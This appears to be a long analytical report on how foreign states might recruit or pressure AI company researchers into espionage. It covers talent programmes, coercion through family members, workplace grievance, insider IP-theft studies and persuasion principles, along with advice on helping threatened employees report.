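Gulf states compete for the same people. Abu Dhabi opened an AI university, gives its students full scholarships, and hired Eric Xing, a Chinese-born professor from Carnegie Mellon, as president. In 2021 Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah University of Science and Technology chose Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German AI pioneer, to lead its AI initiative. Neither man was returning to his home country. The Gulf states mostly attract foreigners with money, senior posts and the promise of building something new, so their offers appeal more to ego than to ideology.

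Governments can also appeal to their own citizens abroad. Ali Alzabarah, the Saudi engineer in the Twitter case, allegedly hoped for a secure position in return. Someone who expects to return home one day may value a government's goodwill more than a single payment.

India's VAIBHAV fellowship, launched in 2023, invites scientists of Indian origin to spend a month or two each year at an Indian institution while keeping their posts abroad. American officials worried about similar part-time arrangements under the Thousand Talents Plan, but the Indian fellowship attracts far less suspicion, partly because of India's relations with the United States. Secrecy also matters, because an employer can manage an arrangement it knows about. When HKU (2023) announced the Young Thousand Talents study, it named India, Hong Kong and Singapore among the places that could recruit young scientists who lack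 funding in the West.

### A gateway to espionage or an alternative to it

There are several good arguments that talent programmes can lead researchers into espionage. Applicants must explain what they would contribute, which gives them a reason to promise more than they may lawfully share. Xiaorong You, a chemist whom a US jury convicted of economic espionage in 2021, had sought Thousand Talents support for a business that would use stolen formulas for drinks-can coatings. Ding applied to a Shanghai programme while he worked at Google.

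Officials who read applications to the programmes also learn where each person works, what they know and that they might be willing to leave. Thousands have applied to Qiming and related schemes. Chinese law requires organisations to support intelligence work, so a ministry could hardly refuse to share those files. China's Ministry of State Security does look for such information; according to NCSC, it told Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in the United States, to collect details about aerospace engineers it might recruit. Anyone who has hidden a contract from their employer has also given the Chinese side something to threaten them with.

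These arguments explain how a programme could lead to espionage, but not how often it does. The Thousand Talents Plan had recruited more than 5,000 people by 2015, and US courts have convicted only a small number of talent-programme participants of stealing trade secrets. Many thefts may go undetected, but membership alone is still weak evidence that someone has stolen trade secrets, and having applied is even weaker evidence.

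The opposing view is that a government that can offer researchers attractive jobs doesn't need spies. NCSC itself says that acquiring top talent can be more valuable than acquiring the technology. Unlike a stolen file, a researcher who moves can solve new problems and train students, and nobody has to risk prison. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, argues that the United States has also gained a great deal from openness by attracting and keeping so many capable Chinese researchers.

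This view is persuasive when a country wants ability and general know-how, but less so when it wants one company's current methods. A researcher who moves to Beijing no longer sees what their old colleagues are doing, and what they remember becomes less useful as methods improve. If the pattern in the Young Thousand Talents study holds for AI, the people with the most authority and resources are the least likely to move. A foreign intelligence service that wants their knowledge would still need someone inside the company.

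An open, full-time move is therefore a poor sign of espionage, although the old employer should still check what the person takes with them. Hidden part-time work is much more concerning, and American pressure may have made it harder to spot. Two people familiar with Chinese recruitment told Reuters that some scientists feared US investigations if they joined a state programme, and that recruiters sometimes offered them jobs at Chinese chip companies' overseas offices instead. One of them said in the Taipei Times report that it was "safer to have one foot in China, one foot out."

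## Pressure on researchers through their families

A researcher can turn down a talent programme and lose only the offer, but refusing is much harder when an official has just visited their parents. Some people think AI companies should worry most about coercion, because neither wealth nor conviction protects against it. An engineer with shares worth $20 million can't buy a passport for a relative if the ministry refuses to issue one. Strong principles may not help either, since a conscientious person can feel a duty to protect a parent as strongly as a duty to keep a secret.

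Coercion also works on people with no debts, grievances or interest in politics, because they may still have a mother in Chengdu or a brother in Tehran. The demand can be small, since a researcher may be able to pass on a valuable method in one conversation.

### Four kinds of pressure

The most direct form of pressure is a threat to a researcher's relatives. Officials can question them, get them fired, stop them from travelling or detain them. They don't have to state the threat openly. If a police officer calls a man to ask about his daughter's work in California, she learns that the police know where they both are. The Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, calls such threats "coercion by proxy".

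Governments can also do relatives favours, such as finding a brother a job or dropping an investigation. Ali Alzabarah, the Saudi engineer at Twitter, allegedly hoped for a position that would provide for his family. A favour is easier to accept than a threat because the researcher can think of what they do in return as gratitude. But once the family depends on the favour, the government can threaten to take it away.

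Governments sometimes put pressure on researchers by restricting their own travel. A government can revoke a passport or refuse consular help, which may endanger the job of someone on a work visa. It can also make researchers unsure whether they could leave again after a visit home. Taking American citizenship gives them another passport, but does little to help them visit a dying parent.

Blackmail over private conduct works only if the target fears exposure. The KGB could threaten to reveal John Vassall's homosexuality, but that threat would mean little to an engineer who is openly gay in San Francisco. The same engineer may still have a lot to hide from relatives or officials in a country that punishes homosexuality. A recruiter could also use an affair, a drug habit or a lie on a visa form, with or without evidence from a honey trap. Recruiters can also create the secret themselves, which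 may be why Soviet officers in Canada wanted signed receipts for payments. A foreign service wants information, so money is unlikely to satisfy it as it might a criminal blackmailer.

### What Article 7 compels

People who discuss coercion usually point to China and to Article 7 of its 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they know about it.

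Read broadly, the law requires a Chinese citizen at an American AI company to help Chinese intelligence agencies if asked, and not to tell the employer. Other articles support this reading. Article 10 lets the agencies work abroad, and Article 14 lets them ask citizens for help. Murray Scot Tanner, an American analyst of Chinese security policy, argued soon after the law passed that it created duties to assist intelligence-gathering.

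On the narrow reading, "in accordance with law" limits the duty to lawful requests, and Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect individual rights. The law punishes people who obstruct intelligence officers but sets no separate penalty for merely declining to help. Chinese leaders have said that the government does not ask companies to spy on other countries.

Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, has argued that the wording of Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law matters less than people suppose, because the authorities have other ways to get cooperation and few people could resist them in court. That seems right for families. Article 7 does not provide for punishing a mother because her son refused to help, but an official could frighten her without such a provision. The article also applies to the mother, so an agency could ask her to phone her son. China does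 not recognise dual nationality, so a researcher who becomes an American citizen should no longer count as a Chinese citizen, but their relatives in China still do.

### Exit bans and travel limits on AI staff

An exit ban stops someone from leaving a country, and governments can use one to pressure a third person. In 2018 China prevented two American siblings, Victor and Cynthia Liu, from going home after a visit. They said the authorities were using them to make their father, a former bank executive wanted for fraud, return to China. Chinese officials said the siblings were themselves suspected of economic crimes. The siblings could not leave until 2021. The case did not involve technology, but the same method could work on an engineer.

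China has since widened its powers. Under rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, officials can impose exit bans on people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). This gives officials a good deal of freedom, because they can act on suspicion without proof.

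Separate restrictions apply to Chinese AI staff. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* (The Straits Times, May 2026) reported that some people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before going abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer. By September, according to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026), the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Both articles are Bloomberg reports that rely on unnamed sources, who did not know how many people the limits covered.

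These limits are meant to keep Chinese technology and talent in China, not to extract secrets from American companies. They matter to a researcher in California mainly because an official can now decide whether some families may travel. If the researcher's sister is married to the founder of a Chinese AI start-up, the official can offer or withhold permission for her to visit. Neither Bloomberg report describes anyone using the limits that way.

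### Counting attempts to silence critics

In transnational repression, a government threatens or harms people abroad, often through their relatives at home. The best-known count comes from Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights. Its report *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) recorded 126 incidents in 2025, which brought the total since 2014 to 1,375. At least 54 governments had tried to silence people this way. China was responsible for 319 of the 1,375 incidents, more than any other country.

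Those figures are a poor guide to how often AI researchers face pressure. They cover governments silencing critics, not stealing technology, and most of the victims are dissidents, activists and members of persecuted minorities. Freedom House counts direct physical acts such as assault, abduction, detention and unlawful deportation, but it does not count threats to relatives case by case. More than half of the 2025 incidents took place in South-East Asia and East Africa, and only ten in the Americas. The count shows that many governments will act against people beyond their borders, and it probably misses many incidents that never became public.

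For *On my campus, I am afraid* (2024), Amnesty International interviewed 32 students at length. They came from mainland China and Hong Kong and had studied in eight countries in Europe and North America. Almost a third said that Chinese officials had harassed their families to stop the students from criticising the government. Officials had threatened to take relatives' passports, get them fired or block their promotions and pensions. In at least three cases, police pressed families to stop supporting the student financially.

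One student, whom Amnesty International calls Rowan, attended a commemoration of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. She had not given her real name to anyone involved or posted about it online. Within hours, security officials told her father in China to "educate his daughter" about such events. Police showed another student's parents transcripts of their own conversations with him on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app.

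A third of 32 people is only about ten, and many of the students were active in protests, so the figure can't be applied to the roughly 900,000 Chinese students abroad. The Chinese embassy in London rejected the findings as "full of subjective assumptions and misinformation", according to Pardafas' *Chinese Students Abroad Facing Beijing's Repression*. But Rowan's account, if accurate, shows that the authorities can identify someone overseas, find her father and deliver a warning on the same day.

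The officials wanted the student's silence, which is much easier to extort than secrets. A frightened student can comply by doing nothing, and officials can see whether she protests again. An engineer would have to copy or describe confidential work, and officials would need an expert to tell whether the information was complete or true.

Governments may try to silence critics abroad and acquire foreign technology at the same time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Foreign Nationals Indicted for Plot to Silence U.S. Dissident* announced charges against Cui Guanghai, from China, and John Miller, from Britain, for stalking a critic in Los Angeles and for smuggling military technology. Prosecutors brought the two sets of charges in different courts. The alleged stalking was a response to the victim's political speech, not a means of getting the technology.

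### The Stanford Review investigation

In May 2025 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published an investigation mainly about technology. It described a man calling himself Charles Chen, who posed as a Stanford student and contacted a woman there who was researching China. He encouraged her to visit the country and talk to him on WeChat. The reporters, Garret Molloy and Elsa Johnson, also interviewed academics, students and China specialists, many of them anonymously. They concluded that China was running a broad effort to collect research at Stanford, partly by getting Chinese students to report on their work.

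Critics objected that the larger claim relied heavily on unnamed sources and encouraged suspicion of Chinese students in general. Sources who feared for their relatives would have good reason to stay anonymous, but readers can't check what they said or how typical it was. The episode involving Chen is more specific, but Chen seems to have used friendliness and offers of travel, not threats to anyone's family. The investigation is therefore a reason to look into pressure on students, but it is weak evidence of how common that pressure is.

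### Two cases of family pressure

The clearest recent case of a scientist coerced through his family is that of Hector Cabrera Fuentes, a Mexican scientist living in Singapore. In 2019 one of his two wives, who was Russian, travelled with her two daughters from Germany to Russia to deal with paperwork, and Russian authorities did not let them leave. When Fuentes visited them in Moscow that May, a Russian official raised their situation and said "We can help each other", according to the FBI affidavit that KSL reported.

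Fuentes told American investigators that he agreed to spy in exchange for getting his daughters out of Russia, according to Mexico News Daily's *From local hero in Oaxaca to Russian spy in the US*. The same official made the threat and offered the favour, which was valuable only because Russia had refused to let them leave. Fuentes's nationality did not protect him, because his family was in Russia.

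His task was to find the car of a US government informant in Miami and note where it was parked. He and his Mexican wife attracted a security guard's attention, and they photographed the number plate despite his instructions not to take pictures. A court sentenced him to four years and a day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Who Acted as Russian Agent Sentenced to Federal Prison Term*. The pressure on his family had made him cooperate, but it produced no technical secrets.

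In 1939 William Sebold, a German-born American who had worked in aircraft factories, was visiting his family in Germany when German intelligence officers questioned him about American planes and pressed him to spy. According to the FBI's history of the case, he agreed because he feared reprisals against his relatives. But he reported the approach to the American consulate in Cologne, and on his return he worked as a double agent for the FBI. His evidence helped convict 33 members of a German spy ring.

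Neither case shows family pressure producing real technical secrets, and there seem to be few well-documented examples of that. There is better evidence that intelligence services are interested in people's ties to home. In 2025 prosecutors charged Yuance Chen and Liren Lai with acting as Chinese agents in the United States. The FBI alleges that Chen photographed a list of US Navy recruits and their home towns, many of which were in China, and investigators believe the information reached Chinese intelligence, according to TribLive. Such a list could help someone find relatives to threaten, but it could equally help a recruiter start a friendly conversation about home.

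### The Palantir case

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian accused of watching and following employees of a technology company in Palo Alto. Prosecutors have not named the company, but a source told Reuters that it was Palantir, whose data-analysis software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. D'iu faces four unproven charges: two related to acting as a Russian agent, one of stalking and one of identity-document fraud, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*.

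Defence24's *Palantir targeted by Russian intelligence* details the FBI's evidence. D'iu told investigators that people he met on Telegram recruited him, paid him and sent him to the United States. When he asked whom he was working for, they said "the motherland". He allegedly photographed employees' laptop screens in a café and left his own computer near the office so his contacts could try to collect data from people nearby.

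On 3 September he allegedly followed an employee's car for almost 50 kilometres towards San Francisco. She called emergency services, and he drove off when she reached a police patrol. He later told police that he had wanted to ask her on a date. FBI agents found a notebook with ten addresses, at least five of them employees' homes. They also found profiles of at least three employees. The Insider's *Russian national arrested in California over surveillance of Palantir employees* reports that the profiles contained relatives' names and assessments of the employees' strengths and weaknesses.

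Prosecutors allege an operation to target and harass staff because their company helped Ukraine, but the photographing of screens suggests that it also aimed to obtain information. Nobody has alleged that D'iu asked an employee for secrets or threatened a relative. The profiles are the most worrying detail, because anyone planning to coerce an employee would want to know about their family, though a service planning to bribe or befriend the employee would want much the same information.

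### Would a frightened employee make a useful spy?

Sebold's case illustrates the main objection to coercion, which is that people who spy under threat usually resent it and can expose the whole operation with one report to the authorities. They may also do as little as possible, or pass on material that looks valuable but isn't. The threat is also hard to keep up, because officials lose their hold on the employee if they let the relatives go, while carrying out the threat gives the employee less reason to obey and more reason to talk.

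This makes coercion a poor basis for a relationship that has to last for years, as Aldrich Ames's did. It matters less when a service wants one thing quickly. An engineer who explains a new training method in a single call may have given away most of what the service needed before deciding whether to report the call. Officials could also start with a threat and then offer help, as in Fuentes's case, so that the person has something to be grateful for.

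People who take coercion seriously argue that the small number of known cases proves little, because successful coercion leaves few traces. There may be no payments to find, and everyone involved has a reason to keep quiet. Even a trial may not reveal the threat, since prosecutors don't have to prove a motive.

Secrecy and fear may hide some cases of coercion, but they don't show that it is common. Family pressure to silence critics is also secret and frightening, yet many victims have described it. If governments used families to obtain technology nearly as often, more engineers who refused, or whose relatives had since left the country, would probably have come forward. The comparison isn't exact, because activists are used to speaking out, and an engineer who gave in would have to confess to a crime, while a student who stopped protesting would not. Governments probably use family pressure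 to obtain technology less often than to silence critics, but more often than court cases suggest.

### How a threatened employee can report safely

An employee is most likely to report a threat if they can do so before handing anything over and without risking their job. A company can help by naming a contact outside the employee's line of management who tells as few people as possible. It should say in advance that nobody will lose pay, promotion or visa sponsorship for reporting a threat. If it has to change an employee's access to secrets for a while, it should agree with them on how to explain this to colleagues. Otherwise colleagues may think the employee was punished for reporting, and stay silent if their own families are threatened.

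Blackmail is much less effective if the employee can tell the company about an affair or a debt without being disciplined. But the company cannot promise to overlook a crime. Someone who has already passed on information needs independent legal advice, because the company's lawyers represent the company rather than the employee.

The WeChat transcripts in Amnesty International's interviews suggest that an employee shouldn't discuss a report with family on an app the government can read. The company shouldn't contact the relatives or make the threat public without the employee's agreement. The employee will know much better than a security team whether publicity would protect the relatives or put them in more danger. The company can't guarantee the relatives' safety and should admit that.

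Since February 2022, the FBI has had a web page that explains how to report transnational repression, and Britain, France and Australia now have similar sites. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan welcome the sites but say police training and direct work with diaspora communities are also needed. They also describe US immigration authorities detaining exiled activists in 2025, and deporting two Russians whom Russia arrested on their return. An employee on a visa may therefore be nervous about approaching any part of the US government, so the company should pay for an independent immigration lawyer before the employee first meets with officials.

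Limits on access protect the employee as well as the company. If copying model weights requires a second person's approval, an engineer under pressure can truthfully say they can't do it alone. This doesn't help if they are asked for information they remember, but it lets them refuse without appearing defiant and gives them time to get help.

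## Grievance and the wish for recognition

A company can do little to stop an official from visiting an engineer's parents, but it decides who gets promoted, who gets credit for a result and who loses their job. Some people who study espionage think resentment over such slights explains more than bribes or beliefs do, because many people have debts or strong political views and never spy. On this view, spies also have wounded pride, and money or a cause appeals to them because they hope it will restore that pride.

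Charney and Irvin (2016) make the broadest version of this case in *The Psychology of Espionage*, suggesting that every MICE motive except coercion may belong under ego, since people use both money and ideology to express how they see themselves. Wilson (2012), in *Reversal Theory*, similarly asks what money represented to a spy, for example achievement, excitement or escape. But Wilson also quotes the CIA officer Aldrich Ames as saying, "I did it for the money. Period." A theorist can always reply that Ames wanted the money out of pride, but then no case could count against the theory. The theory is useful only if it predicts which people will respond to a slight by spying, and when.

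### From failure to relief

David Charney, a psychiatrist in Virginia, joined the defence teams of three captured spies. Robert Hanssen and Earl Pitts had worked for the FBI, and Brian Regan for the agency that runs American spy satellites. Charney concluded that people decide to spy because of "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person".

Colleagues may see only a minor setback in what the future spy feels as a serious personal failure. NOIR for USA, an organisation that promotes Charney's ideas, gives the examples of a missed promotion, a belief that nobody recognises one's exceptional work, and trouble with money or a marriage. Some people drink to escape the sense of failure, while the future spy gets relief from deciding to spy.

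Charney divides a spy's life into ten stages. In the first three, experience leaves the person sensitive to failure, pressures pile up, and a crisis ends in the decision to spy. After recruitment he feels better, because he has done something decisive. Then he has regrets, but he keeps spying, with dormant spells. During this time he feels trapped and lonely and depends on his handler. The last three stages are the period before arrest, the arrest, and brooding in jail. Charney thinks a spy might confess at certain stages if someone offered him the right incentive.

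Charney met each of the three men for a couple of hours a week for a year, according to NOIR for USA. Few researchers have known spies so well, and the men had less reason to be guarded with someone on their own side. But three is a tiny sample, and men in jail may prefer to explain their spying by failure rather than greed. Jeffrey Carney, an American who spied for East Germany, says on the organisation's website that reading the stages made him tremble. That suggests the stages describe the experience of spying well, but they are less useful for predicting who will start, since almost everyone fails at something they care about.

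### Personality, crisis and opportunity

In NOIR for USA's *The Ten Life Stages of the Insider Spy*, Charney writes that spies are made, often by bad luck, rather than born with a fixed personality type that leads them to spy. Ursula Wilder, a CIA psychologist, gives personality a much larger part. In *Why Spy?* (2017), she argues that a troubled personality, a personal crisis and an easy opportunity must come together for someone to spy. She leaves out people who spy from conscience, so her account may not cover someone like Theodore Hall.

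In her account, future spies often feel entitled, crave excitement or want power over others, and lack the calm or sense of responsibility that would hold these traits in check. Such people are more likely than others to lose jobs, fall out with their families and get into debt. During such a crisis, spying can look like the logical way out. They still need a buyer, who is often a professional trained to seem safe and generous. An intelligence officer who notices the crisis may also find ways to make it worse.

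In a companion article, *Why Spy Now?*, Wilder (2017) counts silent, lasting rage over slights that other people never noticed as a crisis. She adds that people who feel unappreciated can find admirers online who encourage them to take revenge.

Much of the evidence comes from Project Slammer, a US government study that interviewed more than 40 imprisoned spies. Its first report found that they thought of themselves as special and deserving, and that they usually hadn't considered spying until they already held a position of trust. If that is right, checks at the time of hiring usually can't uncover a plan to spy, because the person hasn't formed one yet. After Ames's arrest, the CIA surveyed 1,790 randomly chosen employees, who ranked frustrated ambition, anger, lack of recognition and loneliness as the greatest vulnerabilities. Their answers show what CIA staff believed about spies, and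 what they had just read about Ames may have strongly influenced those beliefs.

### How an employer can make things worse

Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in the CIA's journal, add the employer to the story. Their path has four steps:

1. A person arrives with a predisposition, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or ties to a hostile group.
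2. Stress at work, at home or over money puts pressure on that weakness.
3. The person starts to behave in ways that worry others, for example by arguing with colleagues or ignoring security rules.
4. The organisation ignores the problem, or responds in a way that makes it worse.

The risk grows as these factors accumulate. Very few employees go through all four steps, and good handling can stop someone from going further. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for monitoring executives' messages. Several years later he hacked into its systems, and he later said he did it because security staff had humiliated him. He wanted revenge and had no foreign buyer, so the case is better evidence about sabotage than about spying.

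Shaw and Sellers cite figures on espionage from an unpublished 2010 manuscript, in which 78 per cent of the insiders studied had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92 per cent had one before they handed over information. They give no comparison with employees who didn't spy. A poor review, a stressful office or a quarrel with a colleague would count as a bad experience, and most people who have worked for a few years could name one. The second figure is probably higher partly because it covers a longer time.

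Shaw and Sellers also apply the path to Benedict Arnold, the American general who went over to the British in 1780; Chelsea Manning, the soldier who gave secret files to WikiLeaks; and Aaron Alexis, who carried out a mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard. Only Arnold was working for a foreign power. If the path fits all three cases, it may describe troubled employees in general better than spies in particular.

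Financial stress and a sense of failure are hard to separate as motives. Shaw and Sellers list Regan among the spies motivated partly by financial stress, while Charney based a theory of personal failure partly on conversations with Regan. Both descriptions may be correct, because a man who can't pay his debts may feel like a failure.

### What caught spies cannot tell us

All three accounts rely mainly on spies who were caught. A contented, sober spy who gets on with his colleagues may never attract attention, so research on imprisoned spies probably makes spies look angrier and more reckless than they are. Wilder acknowledges this but notes that many of the prisoners had also thought they were too clever to be caught. Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer, started spying after Ames's arrest and expected to do better.

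Hindsight also makes it harder to tell whether a grievance led someone to spy. Once investigators know that someone spied, his missed promotion looks like a cause, but they rarely examine the many other people who missed one and did not spy.

Spying is also so rare that most people flagged by even a good test would be innocent. Wilder notes that about 1.2 million top-secret clearances were active in the United States in 2015. Suppose 20 of the holders were spies, as many as the country arrested in 1984 and 1985 combined. A test that caught 90 per cent of spies and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of everyone else would flag 18 spies and about 60,000 innocent people. Shaw and Sellers themselves say that the science of judging such risks is in its infancy.

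### Employees who thought the work was theirs

Engineers who steal from their employers resemble AI staff more closely than intelligence officers do. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011) studied 48 such thefts, all prosecuted in the United States, for CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. They sorted the thefts into two patterns.

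The "entitled independent", with 27 cases, acts mostly alone and takes information to a new job or a business on the side. The "ambitious leader", with 21 cases, recruits others to steal for a larger purpose, such as founding a rival company. This group also includes people recruited by a leader outside the company.

| Share of cases | Entitled independent | Ambitious leader |
|---|---|---|
| Showed signs of dissatisfaction with the job | 33% | 10% |
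| Had helped develop what they took | 37% | 62% |
| Planned the theft more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% |
| Used explicit deception | 22% | 43% |

Moore and colleagues think many of the entitled independents felt that they owned the work, but they had too few interviews to measure this. They inferred it because 60 per cent had either helped develop what they took or signed an agreement about intellectual property. Signing such an agreement is odd evidence that an employee considers the work his own, since it gives the work to the company. Having helped develop the work is a more sensible measure, but by that measure the ambitious leaders had the stronger claim to ownership.

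The individual cases are more persuasive. One employee stole the company's client database after being refused a raise and threatened to put the company out of business. Praise can have a similar effect. One of the researchers met an employee who seemed a serious risk and whose sense of entitlement had grown after he heard he had saved his company millions of dollars.

These results count against the view that resentment is the main cause. Only 23 per cent of the 48 showed signs of dissatisfaction. All twelve thefts meant to benefit a foreign government or company fell into the ambitious-leader group, where dissatisfaction was rare. A later CERT study in *Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) found 29 thefts for foreign beneficiaries and put 19 of them in that group. More than 70 per cent of the 29 thieves were scientists or engineers, compared with 21 per cent in thefts for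 domestic organisations. In these cases, the wish to achieve something bigger seems to have mattered more than anger at the employer, and the same may be true of Linwei Ding. Moore and colleagues warn against generalising from their sample with any confidence.

In 56 per cent of the cases the insider stole something within a month of resigning, so the weeks around a resignation deserve particular attention, whatever the motive.

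### Grievances inside AI companies

AI staff have had several well-documented reasons to feel slighted. One is a shortage of computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very capable future AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned the following May and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also complained that safety had taken second place to products.

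Limits on publishing can hurt a researcher's reputation, and the Google DeepMind scientists who spoke to the Financial Times knew this. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser at OpenAI, said when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the subjects he thought important. He did not sound bitter, and he thought some restrictions were reasonable for a company.

Even when a company publishes, individuals may get little credit. Google's report on its first Gemini models lists more than a thousand authors, so outsiders can't easily tell who had the important ideas. Academic scientists quarrel about credit too. Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued for years that more famous AI researchers failed to acknowledge earlier work, including his own.

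Lay-offs affect people who thought their skills made them safe. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some in its long-established research laboratory, a few months after offering newcomers very large pay packages. An employee who had spent years there could reasonably have felt that the company valued the new hires more.

These examples are evidence only of grievance. There is no public evidence that a foreign intelligence service exploited any of them, and Leike, Brundage and Schmidhuber all spoke openly. Anger at work is far too common to be a useful sign of spying. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave because the board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, yet none of them is known to have turned to a foreign state.

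If Wilder is right about silent rage, a person who has said nothing may be a greater danger than one who has complained publicly. This could be an engineer who thinks a colleague took credit for his idea, or who resents official suspicion of people born in China. Recruiters can learn from public complaints who is unhappy, but someone who has complained has also found an outlet, and often a new job.

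### Xuechen Li and xAI

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models and had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal account three days before he resigned, then renamed files and deleted records to hide the copying. It also alleges that he had recently sold about $7 million of xAI shares. According to xAI, he later admitted at a meeting with the company that he had taken files, and the company then found more material that he had not disclosed. A judge temporarily restricted his work on AI at OpenAI, but such an order does not decide whether the allegations are true.

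No foreign intelligence service is involved in the lawsuit. The alleged timing and the destination, a competing employer, closely match the CERT cases. But the complaint doesn't describe a grudge, and OpenAI's job offer is enough to explain why he wanted to leave. If he did take the files, he may have felt that they were partly his, wanted an advantage in the new job, or kept them in case they were ever useful. More than a third of the entitled independents in the CERT study had no specific plan for what they took. The case is a good reason to watch what departing employees copy, but it gives little reason to treat unhappy employees as potential spies.

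### Lectures, chairs and laboratories

An overlooked researcher can legally get most kinds of recognition from abroad, such as a conference keynote, a named university chair or a laboratory funded by a talent programme. The praise that comes with these offers is often deserved.

A covert approach can begin in the same way. Collins and colleagues describe a senior research engineer at an American manufacturer. A third party invited him to lecture in his country of birth because of his experience, and during that trip a foreign organisation offered him consulting work. Over more than five years it paid him over $150,000 for his employer's trade secrets, and he had the money sent to relatives to hide it. The lecture invitation may have been sincere. Even if it wasn't, he had little reason to suspect it, because experienced engineers get invitations like that.

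The difference between genuine recognition and an attempt at recruitment usually appears later, in what the host asks for and who is allowed to know. A university that wants a visiting professor can write to the professor's employer and publish the appointment, and it has no need to pay through a relative. A host who asks about unpublished work at the employer, or wants to keep the arrangement private, is no longer just honouring the researcher's achievements. But an intelligence officer can also attend a genuine conference, and a speaker who has just been applauded may be happy to answer the officer's questions over dinner.

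Employees may not report a flattering invitation to lecture, either because it seems harmless or because they fear the company will make them refuse. A company will hear about more of these invitations if it approves most lectures quickly and helps speakers decide beforehand what to leave out.

### What fair treatment can achieve

Fair treatment can remove some grievances. A company can record who contributed to a result it won't publish, so that those researchers can cite the work when they seek promotion. It can explain why one team received chips and another did not, and set a deadline for deciding whether a researcher can publish a paper. Some people will still be disappointed, but they will have less reason to think they were cheated.

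How people leave matters too. Security staff may have to cut off access the moment a company dismisses someone, but they can do it politely. Collins and colleagues recommend reminding departing employees of their agreements and checking that they have returned everything. A company could also tell them what evidence of their own achievements they may keep, so they aren't tempted to copy a whole folder to prove what they did.

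Colleagues are more likely to speak up if they expect the company to help the person they are worried about. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of insider attacks on banks and other financial firms. In 31 per cent of cases, somebody else, most often a co-worker, had specific information about the insider's plans or activities. People keep such worries to themselves partly because they fear ruining a career.

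Shaw and Sellers suggest that analysts could give employees risk scores. They also suggest that American case officers could use such scores to judge potential agents, so a list of a company's unhappiest engineers would be valuable to a foreign service if it leaked. Managers can talk to angry employees about their problems without scoring them.

Charney also wants to help people who have already started spying. He has proposed a National Office for Intelligence Reconciliation, which NOIR for USA's *The Challenges and a New Solution* presents as a new government body for managing the problem of insider spies. The idea makes sense if many spies regret what they have done but are too afraid of prison to stop. The risk is that people might be more willing to start spying if they thought they could later stop without going to prison. An AI company would have to rely on the government to offer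 immunity from prosecution, because it can't promise that itself.

No one has shown that fair treatment reduces espionage, and the small number of known cases makes this very hard to show. Treating staff fairly is still worthwhile because it costs little and harms nobody, unlike searching for suspicious personalities. It will do less to stop someone who has no complaint but wants more than the company can give.

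## The view that relationships matter more than motives

An employee with no complaint about work, no debts and no strong politics may still do a favour for a friend. Some people in intelligence therefore think it is better to start with how a recruiter builds a relationship, and how one small agreement leads to the next, than with a person's weaknesses. Randy Burkett argued for this in detail in a 2013 article for the CIA's journal.

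### Burkett's case against MICE

Burkett starts by asking why any rational person would spy. Spies risk prison or death, and they can't openly enjoy what they earn. Even someone who badly wants a government to fall would be safer leaving the risks to others.

He thinks MICE explains too little about how a person comes to agree to spy and why they continue. Money trouble explains Aldrich Ames's first sale to the KGB, but not why he went on to name so many CIA agents. Victor Cherkashin got the names by persuading Ames that the KGB could protect him only if it knew who might expose him.

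Burkett also thinks MICE makes case officers worse at their work. An officer who believes an agent cares only about money will try to control him by withholding it. Christopher Felix, an American operations officer after the Second World War, had often seen colleagues do this, and thought it could reduce an agent to "a mere pensioner" whose information was unreliable. Burkett would rather ask how much influence the officer has over the agent, judging it, for example, by whether the agent admits when he doesn't know something.

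Burkett's alternative comes from Robert Cialdini, an American psychologist who studied how salespeople, fundraisers and confidence tricksters get people to say yes. In his 1984 book *Influence*, Cialdini argued that people rely on mental shortcuts because they can't think every decision through. These shortcuts usually serve them well, but a skilled persuader can exploit them. Burkett's colleague Steve Kleinman turned Cialdini's six principles into the mnemonic RASCLS: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof.

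### The six principles and the research behind them

Reciprocation is the feeling that one ought to return a favour. CIA trainers told new officers always to offer an agent something to eat or drink, and Burkett thinks reciprocation is the real reason for the custom. Help with a visa or a minor problem can create the same sense of obligation.

A concession can do so too. A boy scout once tried to sell Cialdini a five-dollar circus ticket and, when he hesitated, offered him a one-dollar chocolate bar instead. Cialdini bought two, though he says he doesn't like chocolate. In a 1975 experiment, he and his colleagues asked students to take young offenders to the zoo for two hours. About 17 per cent agreed, but half agreed to the trip if the researchers had first asked them for two years of weekly counselling. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 and found the effect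 again.

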